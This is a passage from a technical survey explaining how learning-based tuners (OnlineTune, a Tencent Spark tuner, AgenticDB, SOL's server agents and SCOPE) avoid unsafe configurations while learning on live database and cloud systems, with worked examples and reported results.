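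OnlineTune predicts performance with a Gaussian process, as COL did for radio networks. From each candidate's predicted performance μ and the uncertainty σ (a standard deviation), it calculates

lower bound = μ − βσ  and  upper bound = μ + βσ

where β controls how cautious it is. A candidate passes if its lower bound is above τ.

Suppose the ticket shop's database handles 1,000 transactions a second with its default configuration, and β is 2. OnlineTune is considering three larger caches:

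| Cache increase | Predicted transactions per second | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,060 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,100 | Yes |
| Medium | 1,150 | 50 | 1,050 | 1,250 | Yes |
| Large | 1,300 | 200 | 900 | 1,700 | No |

The large increase has the best prediction, but it doesn't pass because it might be worse than the default. OnlineTune usually picks the passing candidate with the highest upper bound, so it tries the medium increase. If the database then handles 1,180 transactions a second, the model also becomes more certain about similar configurations. It might now predict 1,280 for the large increase, with a standard deviation of 100. The lower bound would be 1,080, so OnlineTune could try the large increase next.

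With a small probability, OnlineTune instead picks the most uncertain candidate at the edge of the safe set. This helps it discover more safe configurations, but these trials are among the most likely to fail.

The database can't run the default and a new configuration at the same time, so τ has to be an estimate while OnlineTune tries new configurations. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator can measure τ or predict it from past data. If the estimate is 1,000 when the default would handle 1,100, OnlineTune could approve a configuration that handles only 1,050.

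### Adjusting to the workload

The model's description of the current conditions includes how fast queries arrive and what kinds they are. A neural network converts the text of each query into a list of numbers, and OnlineTune averages these lists. OnlineTune also uses the database's estimates of how many rows the queries will examine and what share of those rows they will filter out, and checks whether the queries use an index.

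OnlineTune groups similar conditions and trains a separate model for each group. When a familiar workload returns, it can reuse the model it trained earlier. Grouping also keeps the calculations fast because each model handles fewer observations. The time a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data would take about 1,000 times as long.

### A small region and a set of expert rules

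OnlineTune tunes 40 settings at once. With only ten possible values for each, there would be 10⁴⁰ configurations, too many to check. The model's predictions are also less reliable for configurations unlike any already tried.

OnlineTune therefore searches a small region around the best configuration it has found so far. At first, the region extends about 5% of each setting's range from that configuration. Its radius doubles after several improvements in a row and halves after several failures. If the search stalls, OnlineTune searches along a line through the best configuration, either in a random direction or by changing one important setting.

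Expert rules then remove some of the remaining candidates. Most of these rules come from MysqlTuner, an existing tool that suggests ranges for settings. One rule keeps the total size of the buffers below the machine's physical memory.

These rules resemble the hand-written bounds in VMware's patent, except that OnlineTune can overrule them. If the model repeatedly recommends a configuration that a rule forbids, OnlineTune eventually ignores the rule and tries the configuration on the live database. If such trials are safe often enough, it loosens the rule. This stops an overcautious rule from permanently excluding the best configuration. Operators can make OnlineTune wait longer before it tests a rule they trust. They would need to make that wait effectively endless for the memory rule, because it should not be tested on a live database.

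### Twenty hours of tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested OnlineTune on a MySQL database running on a cloud server with eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. They tuned only settings that can be changed without a restart. The default was a configuration written by experienced database administrators. Each main test lasted 400 three-minute intervals, or 20 hours.

The researchers tested OnlineTune on three benchmark workloads: TPC-C, JOB (a set of 113 complex analytical queries) and a simulation of Twitter. They kept changing the mix of queries during the tests. They compared OnlineTune with two reinforcement-learning tuners, QTune and a DDPG agent modelled on CDBTune, and with two tuners that use Bayesian optimization, one resembling OtterTune and the other from *ResTune* by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), many of whom also worked on OnlineTune. ResTune looks for configurations that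 meet a performance limit, but it has to try some that break the limit to find where it is.

Between 22.2% and 97.8% of the four tuners' recommendations were unsafe, or about 89 to 391 out of 400, depending on the tuner and workload. These tuners also caused several system failures. OnlineTune caused none, and it made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations than the other four. These ranges are consistent with OnlineTune having about eight unsafe intervals in one test and two in another, which would total 24 minutes and 6 minutes out of 20 hours.

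OnlineTune also improved total performance by 16.2% to 21.9% over the administrators' configuration. These totals cover the whole test, including the time OnlineTune spent learning, so the gains outweighed the losses from bad trials.

In another test, the workload switched between TPC-C and JOB every 100 intervals. After the first switch to JOB, several configurations had slightly higher latency than the default. OnlineTune adapted faster when JOB returned, because it already had a model for that workload. The researchers also used six hours of recorded queries from a real database-monitoring service. A few early configurations were unsafe, but all of them performed within 10% of the default, and total performance was 39.4% higher. Because the queries were recorded, no customers were depending on the database in this test either.

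Caution can slow down the search. The table shows the largest improvement each tuner found in a separate test with constant workloads and, in brackets, how many trials the tuner needed to come within 10% of the estimated best performance.

| Tuner | Method | TPC-C | Twitter | JOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineTune | Safe Bayesian optimization | 17.0% (176) | 48.2% (129) | 11.7% (141) |
| OtterTune-style | Bayesian optimization | 20.0% (74) | 43.4% (158) | 7.8% (never) |
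| ResTune | Bayesian optimization | 12.0% (never) | 47.0% (10) | 11.8% (155) |
| DDPG | Reinforcement learning | 16.7% (76) | 35.8% (never) | 7.6% (never) |
| QTune | Reinforcement learning | 12.0% (never) | 8.1% (never) | 11.2% (168) |

On TPC-C, OnlineTune took almost nine hours to find a configuration that good, while the DDPG agent took less than four. On the other two workloads, OnlineTune was faster than both reinforcement-learning tuners. Staying near good configurations seems to help the search as well as make it safer, particularly when there is time for only a few hundred trials.

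### Which safeguards mattered

Zhang and colleagues also removed OnlineTune's safeguards one at a time. Removing the model's lower-bound check led to many more unsafe recommendations than removing the expert rules, because the rules cover only a few of the ways a configuration can go wrong. Searching the whole range of settings instead of a small region also made OnlineTune less safe, partly because it tried too many extreme values. The version with no safeguards performed worst.

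The rules still helped with settings whose effects the model predicted poorly. One setting limits how many threads can work inside the database at once, but its default value of 0 means no limit. The model treats similar numbers as having similar effects, so after good results at 0, OnlineTune is likely to try 1. A setting of 1 allows only one thread at a time and makes the database much slower. An expert rule prevents this by rejecting limits below half the number of virtual processors.

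### Why some unsafe configurations got through

Like COL, OnlineTune assumes that performance changes smoothly as settings change, but a database's performance can collapse suddenly, for example when it runs out of memory. The model also assumes that random variation in the measurements follows a bell curve. *Centrum* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a model made of many decision trees, which makes fewer assumptions of this kind, but it is designed to find faster configurations, not to keep the trials safe.

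Even if the assumptions hold, the bound allows some failures. With β = 2, a candidate whose lower bound equals τ has about a 2.3% chance of being worse than the default, so about nine of 400 such trials would be unsafe. Most candidates that pass have a larger margin, but those deliberately tried at the edge of the safe set often don't.

The way OnlineTune models the workload may be another cause. Its published formula adds one term for the configuration to another for the workload and data. Within a group, a change in workload therefore raises or lowers the predictions for all configurations by the same amount. If a large sorting buffer beats the default for one mix of queries, the model predicts the same advantage for every other mix in the group. Zhang and colleagues' tests show that the best settings differ between workloads. Using a separate model for each group reduces this problem only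 if workloads that need different settings end up in different groups.

OnlineTune also reacts late to sudden changes. It examines the workload at the start of each interval and keeps one configuration until the next. Zhang and colleagues argue that real workloads change gradually enough for this to be acceptable. But the ticket shop's traffic more than doubles when its noon email goes out, so a configuration chosen at 11:59 could be wrong for the first two minutes after the email. Much shorter intervals don't solve the problem. OnlineTune made more unsafe recommendations with five-second intervals than with one-minute intervals, because performance varied a lot over such short periods even when the settings stayed the same.

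The number of unsafe recommendations also depends on the choice of default. When the default is an expert's configuration, one that is 1% slower counts as unsafe, although customers would hardly notice, whereas a slow configuration can count as safe if the default is poor. In one test, Zhang and colleagues started from MySQL's standard configuration, with a 128 MB cache, instead of the administrators' configuration, with 13 GB. OnlineTune stayed above the lower threshold, but it took about 150 intervals, or seven and a half hours, to perform about as well as when it started from the better default. An operator with a service-level objective would also need to set τ to that target, since beating the default doesn't guarantee meeting the target.

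### Tuning 25,000 jobs at Tencent

*Towards General and Efficient Online Tuning for Spark* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method used in production at the technology company Tencent. The method tunes Spark, a system that processes large amounts of data across many machines. Many Spark jobs run every hour or every day, so the tuner tries one new configuration each time a job runs, without needing a copy of the system or any extra runs.

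The tuner's safety limit is much looser than OnlineTune's. At Tencent, a job could use up to twice the time or resources it used with the configuration that engineers had set by hand. Suppose the ticket shop's nightly sales report normally takes 60 minutes, so its limit is 120. The tuner adds γ standard deviations to the predicted time, where γ is at most 1, and approves the configuration if the total is within the limit. With γ = 1, a prediction of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of 15 gives 115, which passes. If the total were exactly 120, the report would have a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. That risk may be acceptable for a report that can finish late, but would be far too high for the database that takes the shop's orders.

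In tests on six standard jobs, 93.00% of the tuner's configurations were safe, compared with 69.67% for ordinary Bayesian optimization. With 30 trials per job, that is an average of about two unsafe configurations per job instead of nine.

Some trials skip this check. In the published procedure, every fifth configuration is a small adjustment to the best one so far, and the tuner doesn't compare it with the limit. At Tencent, the first three configurations for a new job came from similar jobs, before the tuner had any results for the new one. About seven of a job's 20 trials would therefore have had no safety check, although most of them started from configurations that had already worked well on that job or a similar one.

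Li and colleagues report results for about 25,000 production jobs, both during tuning and afterwards:

| Average change from the manual configuration | During 20 tuning runs | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Memory use | −2.28% | −57.00% |
| Processor use | +5.82% | −34.93% |
| Running time | −1.63% | −10.72% |

Learning therefore added very little processor use on average. The extra over 20 runs equals the processor use of 1.16 normal runs, and the tuned configuration saves that much in four runs. Average results also stayed within the limits during tuning, but Li and colleagues don't say how many individual production runs exceeded them.

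Conditions can also change after tuning. The tuner takes the size of a job's data into account. If privacy rules make the size unavailable, it uses the hour or day of the week instead. If a job keeps performing worse than expected, the tuner starts experimenting again.

### Checking a configuration and undoing it

OnlineTune avoids failed restarts by leaving out every setting that requires a restart, but some of those settings can greatly affect performance. *PLRTune* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement-learning tuner, points out that tuning is especially difficult on a single server that has to restart between trials. Many methods waste a lot of trials before they find a competitive configuration.

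*AgenticDB*, released by Yang, Wang and colleagues in June 2026, does change settings that need a restart. A language model diagnoses what is slowing the database and proposes new settings for the database or the operating system. A separate program, the Validator, then uses fixed rules to check that each setting exists, has an allowed value within the hardware's limits, and has no known conflicts with other settings. If a configuration passes these checks but then fails, a recovery component reads the error logs and either repairs the configuration or restores the last one that worked.

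Without constraints, a language model might propose almost any configuration. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) criticizes existing tuners, including those based on language models, for trying harmful configurations without first checking whether the reasoning behind them is trustworthy. The paper's own system keeps a confidence score for each tuning rule and updates the score after every trial.

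In one of Yang and colleagues' three examples of their safeguards at work, the language model proposed separating simultaneous transactions less strictly. MySQL allows this, but it changes what data a transaction can read while others are running, so the benchmark would no longer have measured the same task. The Validator rejected the proposal in less than a hundredth of a second, avoiding a trial of about 90 seconds. In another example, it rejected an operating-system setting that the server didn't support.

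In the third, the Validator missed a problem. The language model set PostgreSQL, another widely used database, to keep only a minimal log while other settings still let it send its log to other servers, and PostgreSQL can't start with that combination. The recovery component found the conflict in the error logs, restored the earlier log setting and restarted the database. On a live system, customers would have had no database until then. A fixed rule could have caught the conflict, since PostgreSQL's documentation describes it, though Yang and colleagues present it as hard to detect in advance.

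These examples show that the safeguards can work, but not how often they do. Yang and colleagues don't report how many bad configurations reached the database or how long it was unavailable. They also tested AgenticDB only on benchmarks, where it found the fastest configuration on all eight workloads and CDBTune came last on seven. Each tuner had at most 100 minutes, which is very little time for a reinforcement-learning agent that starts with no experience.

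AgenticDB mainly checks whether a configuration is valid, while OnlineTune checks whether it is likely to be fast. The ticket shop would want both checks and rules about data loss. MySQL normally writes each transaction to disk before confirming it. Yang and colleagues list a setting that can relax this among those AgenticDB may change. Relaxing it makes the database faster, but a crash could then erase about the last second of orders. OnlineTune's definition would count the change as safe because throughput would rise. To prevent the change, the shop would have to lock that setting or add a rule that the tuner can never override.

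## SOL: safeguards for learning agents on cloud servers

OnlineTune can keep a database safe only if its measurements are correct and its program keeps running. A provider with millions of servers can't count on either. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for building learning agents that stay safe when their data is wrong, their model is bad or their program stalls.

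### Why the agent has to learn on the server

A cloud provider divides each server into virtual machines (VMs), which it rents to customers. It also runs small programs on the server to manage it. Wang and colleagues counted 77 of these programs in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. None learned on the server, but 27 (35%) could benefit from doing so. Those 27 collect measurements, watch for faults or divide up resources.

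A single central model would be simpler to train, but it would often respond too slowly. One of the agents described below reads processor use every 50 microseconds and predicts demand for the next 25 milliseconds, so an answer from elsewhere in the network could arrive too late. The volume of data is also a problem, since scanning the memory of a single 16 GB VM every 300 milliseconds produces 100 MB of readings a minute.

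Because the agent learns on the server, the provider can't fully test it beforehand. Engineers can check the code, but the agent learns its model only once a customer's VM is running, and the result differs from server to server. The provider can't see inside the VM, so it doesn't know whether the customer runs a ticket shop or a video encoder, or how long the shop's visitors wait. Customers can also change what they run at any time.

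An agent with an accurate model can still cause problems if it is delayed. Management programs like these agents have low priority and strict limits, for example 1% of the processor and 200 MB of memory. A busy server may pause an agent for an unpredictable time while the agent's last decision stays in force.

### Three agents and the harm they can do

Wang and colleagues built three agents with SOL:

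| Agent | What it controls | How it learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | Processor speed, every second | Reinforcement learning | Wastes power on programs that gain nothing |
| SmartHarvest | Idle cores lent to other work, every 25 milliseconds | Classification | Leaves a customer short of cores |
| SmartMemory | How often to scan each region of memory, every 38 seconds | Multi-armed bandit | Puts busy data in slow memory |

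SmartOverclock is the only one of the agents that uses reinforcement learning in the full sense. Its algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The agent can't observe a customer's response times, so it uses an increase in the VM's instructions per second as a sign that a faster processor helps. It follows its policy 90% of the time and otherwise picks a speed at random, or about 8,640 times a day.

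The SmartHarvest agent lends cores that customers have paid for but aren't using to a low-priority VM, and must return them before the customers notice. This is hard because demand can rise in short bursts. In an earlier paper, *SmartHarvest*, Wang, Arya and colleagues (2021) measured a web search service that kept an average of 1.3 of its 10 cores busy, but whose peak use within each 25-millisecond window averaged seven cores. They therefore trained the agent to err toward lending too few cores. For a 10-core VM, the penalty for lending one core too many is 11 times the penalty for lending one too few.

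SmartMemory manages servers that have a small amount of fast memory and a larger amount of cheap, slow memory. It scans each region of memory to measure how heavily it is used, then marks the less used regions for the slow memory. Scanning slows programs down, so the agent learns the lowest scanning rate that still measures use accurately. The agent is a multi-armed bandit, so, like OnlineTune, it doesn't plan for delayed effects.

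### Four checks and their safe defaults

SOL splits each agent into two loops that run separately. The Model loop collects data, learns and makes predictions that each have an expiry time. The Actuator loop changes the server's settings and is simple enough to keep working when the Model loop is stuck. Each agent's developer has to write the checks, and SOL runs them on a schedule.

| Check | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
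|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Discards impossible readings | Discards impossible readings and periods when customers used every available core | Discards failed scans |
| Model | If overclocking has earned too little over ten decisions, uses normal speed | If customers run out of spare cores too often, lends fewer | If scans miss over 25% of memory accesses, lets only the least busy 5% of regions move |
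| Late prediction | After 5 seconds, restores normal speed | After 100 milliseconds, returns all cores | Leaves data where it is |
| Effect on the server | If the processor has done little useful work recently, restores normal speed | If customers' programs wait too long for a core, returns all cores | If over 20% of accesses go to slow memory, brings back the 100 busiest regions |

The first check removes bad readings before the model can learn from them. Impossible readings are easy to recognize, such as one showing more instructions per second than the processor can complete at its top speed. If too few valid readings remain, SOL sends the Actuator a safe default instead of a prediction.

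SmartHarvest also has to discard some correct readings taken when a VM is using all its cores, because they don't show whether it needs more. Suppose the ticket shop's VM has four cores and is using all four. It might need exactly four, or ten. If the agent records a demand of four, it will predict four next time, supply four and again measure four in use. The shop could stay short of cores while the agent's predictions appear perfect.

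The second check compares the model's predictions with what happened. SmartMemory, for example, scans a random 10% of regions at the highest rate and uses the results to estimate how many accesses its normal scans miss. While a model fails this check, SOL replaces its predictions with defaults but lets it keep learning, so the model can recover without an engineer's help.

The third check covers predictions that are late or have expired. The fourth monitors only the server, not the model, much as the load balancer's fallback used only queue lengths. In SmartHarvest, it measures how long customers' programs wait for a core. In the original design, if at least 1% of waits exceed 50 microseconds in two consecutive half-second periods, the agent returns every core and stops lending for ten seconds.

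Every agent also needs a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server's normal settings. Operators can run this function at any time without knowing how the agent works, even if the agent has crashed.

### Thirty seconds without a prediction

In one test of SmartOverclock, a server received a batch of demanding requests every 100 seconds and sat idle once it had finished them. Wang and colleagues paused the Model for 30 seconds just as a batch ended, which is the worst moment for a delay:

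1. The batch ends with the processor still running fast, although it has nothing left to do.
2. For five seconds, the Actuator waits for a prediction and leaves the speed unchanged.
3. The Actuator stops waiting and restores normal speed.
4. After 30 seconds, the Model resumes and the Actuator can use its predictions again.

The delay increased power use by 3%. In a version whose Actuator waited for the Model, the processor ran fast for the full 30 seconds and power use rose by 36%.

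The fourth check would have been too slow to help. It restores normal speed only if the 90th percentile of a measure of useful work over the past 100 seconds is below a threshold. At least 90% of those readings must therefore be low, which takes about 90 seconds of idleness after a busy period. This check is better suited to a VM that sits idle for many minutes.

### Breaking the agents on purpose

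Fault injection means deliberately introducing failures to see how a system copes. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single test server with benchmark programs, so no customers were at risk.

| Agent | Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings are impossible | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the top speed for a program limited by its disk | Power use rises 268% | Power use rises 18% |
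| SmartOverclock | Prediction is 30 seconds late | Power use rises 36% | Power use rises 3% |
| SmartHarvest | Model learns from periods when every core was busy | Tail latency rises by up to 40% | Rise is well below 10% |
| SmartHarvest | Model predicts too little demand | Tail latency rises | Rise is up to four times smaller |
| SmartHarvest | Prediction is one second late as demand increases | Tail latency rises by up to 30% | Rise is up to three times smaller |

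SmartMemory was tested on a program that ran for 150 seconds and slept for 80, which made its use of memory hard to learn. The target was for at least 80% of memory accesses to go to fast memory. The agent met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

The SmartMemory test also shows why an agent needs more than one check. With only the check on effects, the agent recovered immediately from two early violations. But about 800 seconds in, the model's predictions were wrong for several periods in a row, and the agent took minutes to recover from the resulting violation. With the model check also on, SOL stopped using the bad predictions and avoided that violation.

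These experiments show that each safeguard handles the failure it was designed for. For instance, the bad readings were all outside the possible range, which is what the data check tests for. A faulty counter that reported half the true value would pass that check, and later checks would have to catch the effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't detect all bad data in advance. They also warn that problems with the workload, the model and the server can occur together, but they injected only one kind of fault at a time.

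The tests provide little evidence about the physical risks of overclocking. The processor could run at up to 2.6 GHz, but the researchers treated 1.5 GHz as its normal speed and 2.3 GHz as its top speed. They could measure wasted power this way, but not the wear from running a chip beyond its design limits.

The safeguards also reduce the benefit of learning. While a default is in effect, a busy program runs at normal speed, idle cores go unused, or data that could move to cheap memory stays in fast, expensive memory. SmartMemory normally cut the need for fast memory by 51% to 64%, and its cautious default would give up most of that saving. Wang and colleagues don't measure these losses or report how often a check overrides a model that is working properly.

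Exploration reduces performance even when nothing is broken. Always running at top speed completed the batches 13% faster than SmartOverclock did, but used twice as much power.

### Problems that one server can't detect

A SOL agent monitors only its own server, but servers in the same rack share a power supply. If many agents overclock at once, the rack can exceed its power limit, and the provider has to slow the rack's servers down. *SmartOClock* (Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues, 2024), a later system from Microsoft, addresses this by giving each server a power budget and a limit on overclocking time. The server approves a request to overclock only if it predicts that it will stay within both.

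In simulations based on production records, approving every overclocking request in the racks with the highest power use triggered 118.6 times as many of these slowdowns as an ideal controller with complete information. SmartOClock triggered 6.3 times as many as the ideal controller. The limit on overclocking time protects the processors, since overclocking a processor half the time could age it by five years in less than a year.

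Stojkovic and colleagues also question whether a provider can judge a customer's needs from processor measurements. In their tests, some services met their latency targets at high processor use, while others missed them at low use. Their system therefore lets customers specify when they need more speed, for example when response times exceed a threshold. These conditions give the controller a better measure of harm than instructions per second, but customers have to provide them.

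Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, criticize SOL for tying each check to one agent. Several agents can affect the same outcome, such as how long programs wait for memory, and no single agent's checks cover it. SOL also leaves developers to write the checks, which takes considerable effort. Saxena, Chen and colleagues propose short rules that each state a required property and a response. Software would turn these rules into monitors inside the operating system.

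Saxena and colleagues use the example of LinnOS, a model that predicts which storage requests will be slow so that the system can send them to another drive. A rule checks once a second and disables the model if more than 5% of requests wrongly go to a slow drive. Average delays fell after the rule took effect. The published rule has no step for turning the model back on, whereas SOL lets a model return once it passes its checks. They also warn that several such rules could work against each other, with the response to one violation causing the next.

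### SCOPE: staying close to what worked

All of SOL's checks leave the agent free to experiment. SmartOverclock, for instance, makes random choices without any prediction of their effects. *SCOPE* (Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2022) instead limits which settings a learner may try. It adjusts a server's hardware while a data-processing job runs, aiming to finish the job quickly without exceeding a power limit. It chooses the processor speed, the number of cores and three other settings, with 1,920 possible combinations.

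The operator supplies a starting configuration that is known to be safe. SCOPE then repeats four steps:

1. Measure power and progress every second. If power reaches the limit, go to step 2 immediately. Otherwise, wait until the end of the interval, which lasts 5 to 30 seconds.
2. List the untried configurations within a distance γ of the last safe one.
3. Use a Gaussian process to predict the power each would need, and keep those predicted to stay below the limit.
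4. Switch to the one with the best predicted performance. If none passes, switch to the one with the lowest predicted power.

SCOPE uses only the prediction itself and, unlike OnlineTune, doesn't allow for uncertainty. Its main protection is the assumption that similar configurations need similar amounts of power, but its definition of "similar" is fairly loose. Kim and colleagues scale each setting so that its full range has a length of 1, and they set γ to 1. Going from 2 to 12 cores per socket, which they give as an example of a large change, is a move of 10/11, or 0.91, so SCOPE may do it in one step if nothing else changes much.

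But a smaller γ was less safe. With γ at 0.5, power exceeded the limit in 3.04% of measurements, compared with 0.93% with γ at 1. Some settings, such as the number of processor sockets in use, have only two values, and switching between them is a move of 1. With γ below 1, SCOPE can't change those settings, so it has fewer ways to save power.

Kim and colleagues tested SCOPE on a research cloud with 12 jobs, five power limits and ten starting configurations. In the last column below, the figures for the other methods are approximate because they are SCOPE's 0.93% multiplied by the reported ratios.

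| Method | How it works | Measurements over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | As described above | 0.93% |
| SCOPE without the distance rule | Considers every untried configuration | 1.3% |
| Offline | Tests half of all configurations on the same job beforehand, then stops learning | 3.4% |
| StageOPT | Maps safe configurations first, then optimizes among them | 11% |
| Bayesian optimization | Looks for speed and ignores the power limit | 43% |
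| RAPL | Intel's built-in power limiter | 50% |

These figures are direct evidence about harm during learning, because SCOPE starts each job with no data and learns while the job runs. A job that takes two and a half minutes would exceed its limit for one to two seconds. Jobs also finished 1.6 times as fast with SCOPE as with the starting configuration.

The comparison with RAPL overstates SCOPE's advantage. RAPL changes only processor speeds and couldn't reach the lowest limits in the test, so it broke them constantly. The distance rule accounts for only a small part of SCOPE's advantage, since SCOPE did almost as well without it. Continuing to learn seems to matter more. StageOPT stops updating its safe set after the first stage, so it can't respond when a job starts to need more power. Kim and colleagues chose γ and the interval length using these same jobs, so SCOPE might do worse on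 new ones.

SCOPE's predictions were often wrong. By the end of a job, only about 66% of the configurations it predicted to be safe were safe, compared with 33% without the distance rule. Violations were still rare, partly because SCOPE leaves a configuration at the first reading over the limit, so an unsafe configuration may run for only a second, while a safe one can run for 30.

SCOPE can react that quickly only if the power meter and SCOPE itself are working, and SOL's design doesn't assume either. If the meter read too low, SCOPE would learn that dangerous configurations were safe and would detect no violation. If SCOPE stalled, the server would keep its current configuration even if the job began to draw more power.

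SCOPE also has no safe default. Its published procedure excludes every configuration it has already tried, so after a violation it moves to one it hasn't tried. Adding SOL's timeout would be simple, because the operator already supplies a safe starting configuration to return to. In Kim and colleagues' tests, jobs that stayed in their starting configuration never exceeded the power limit.
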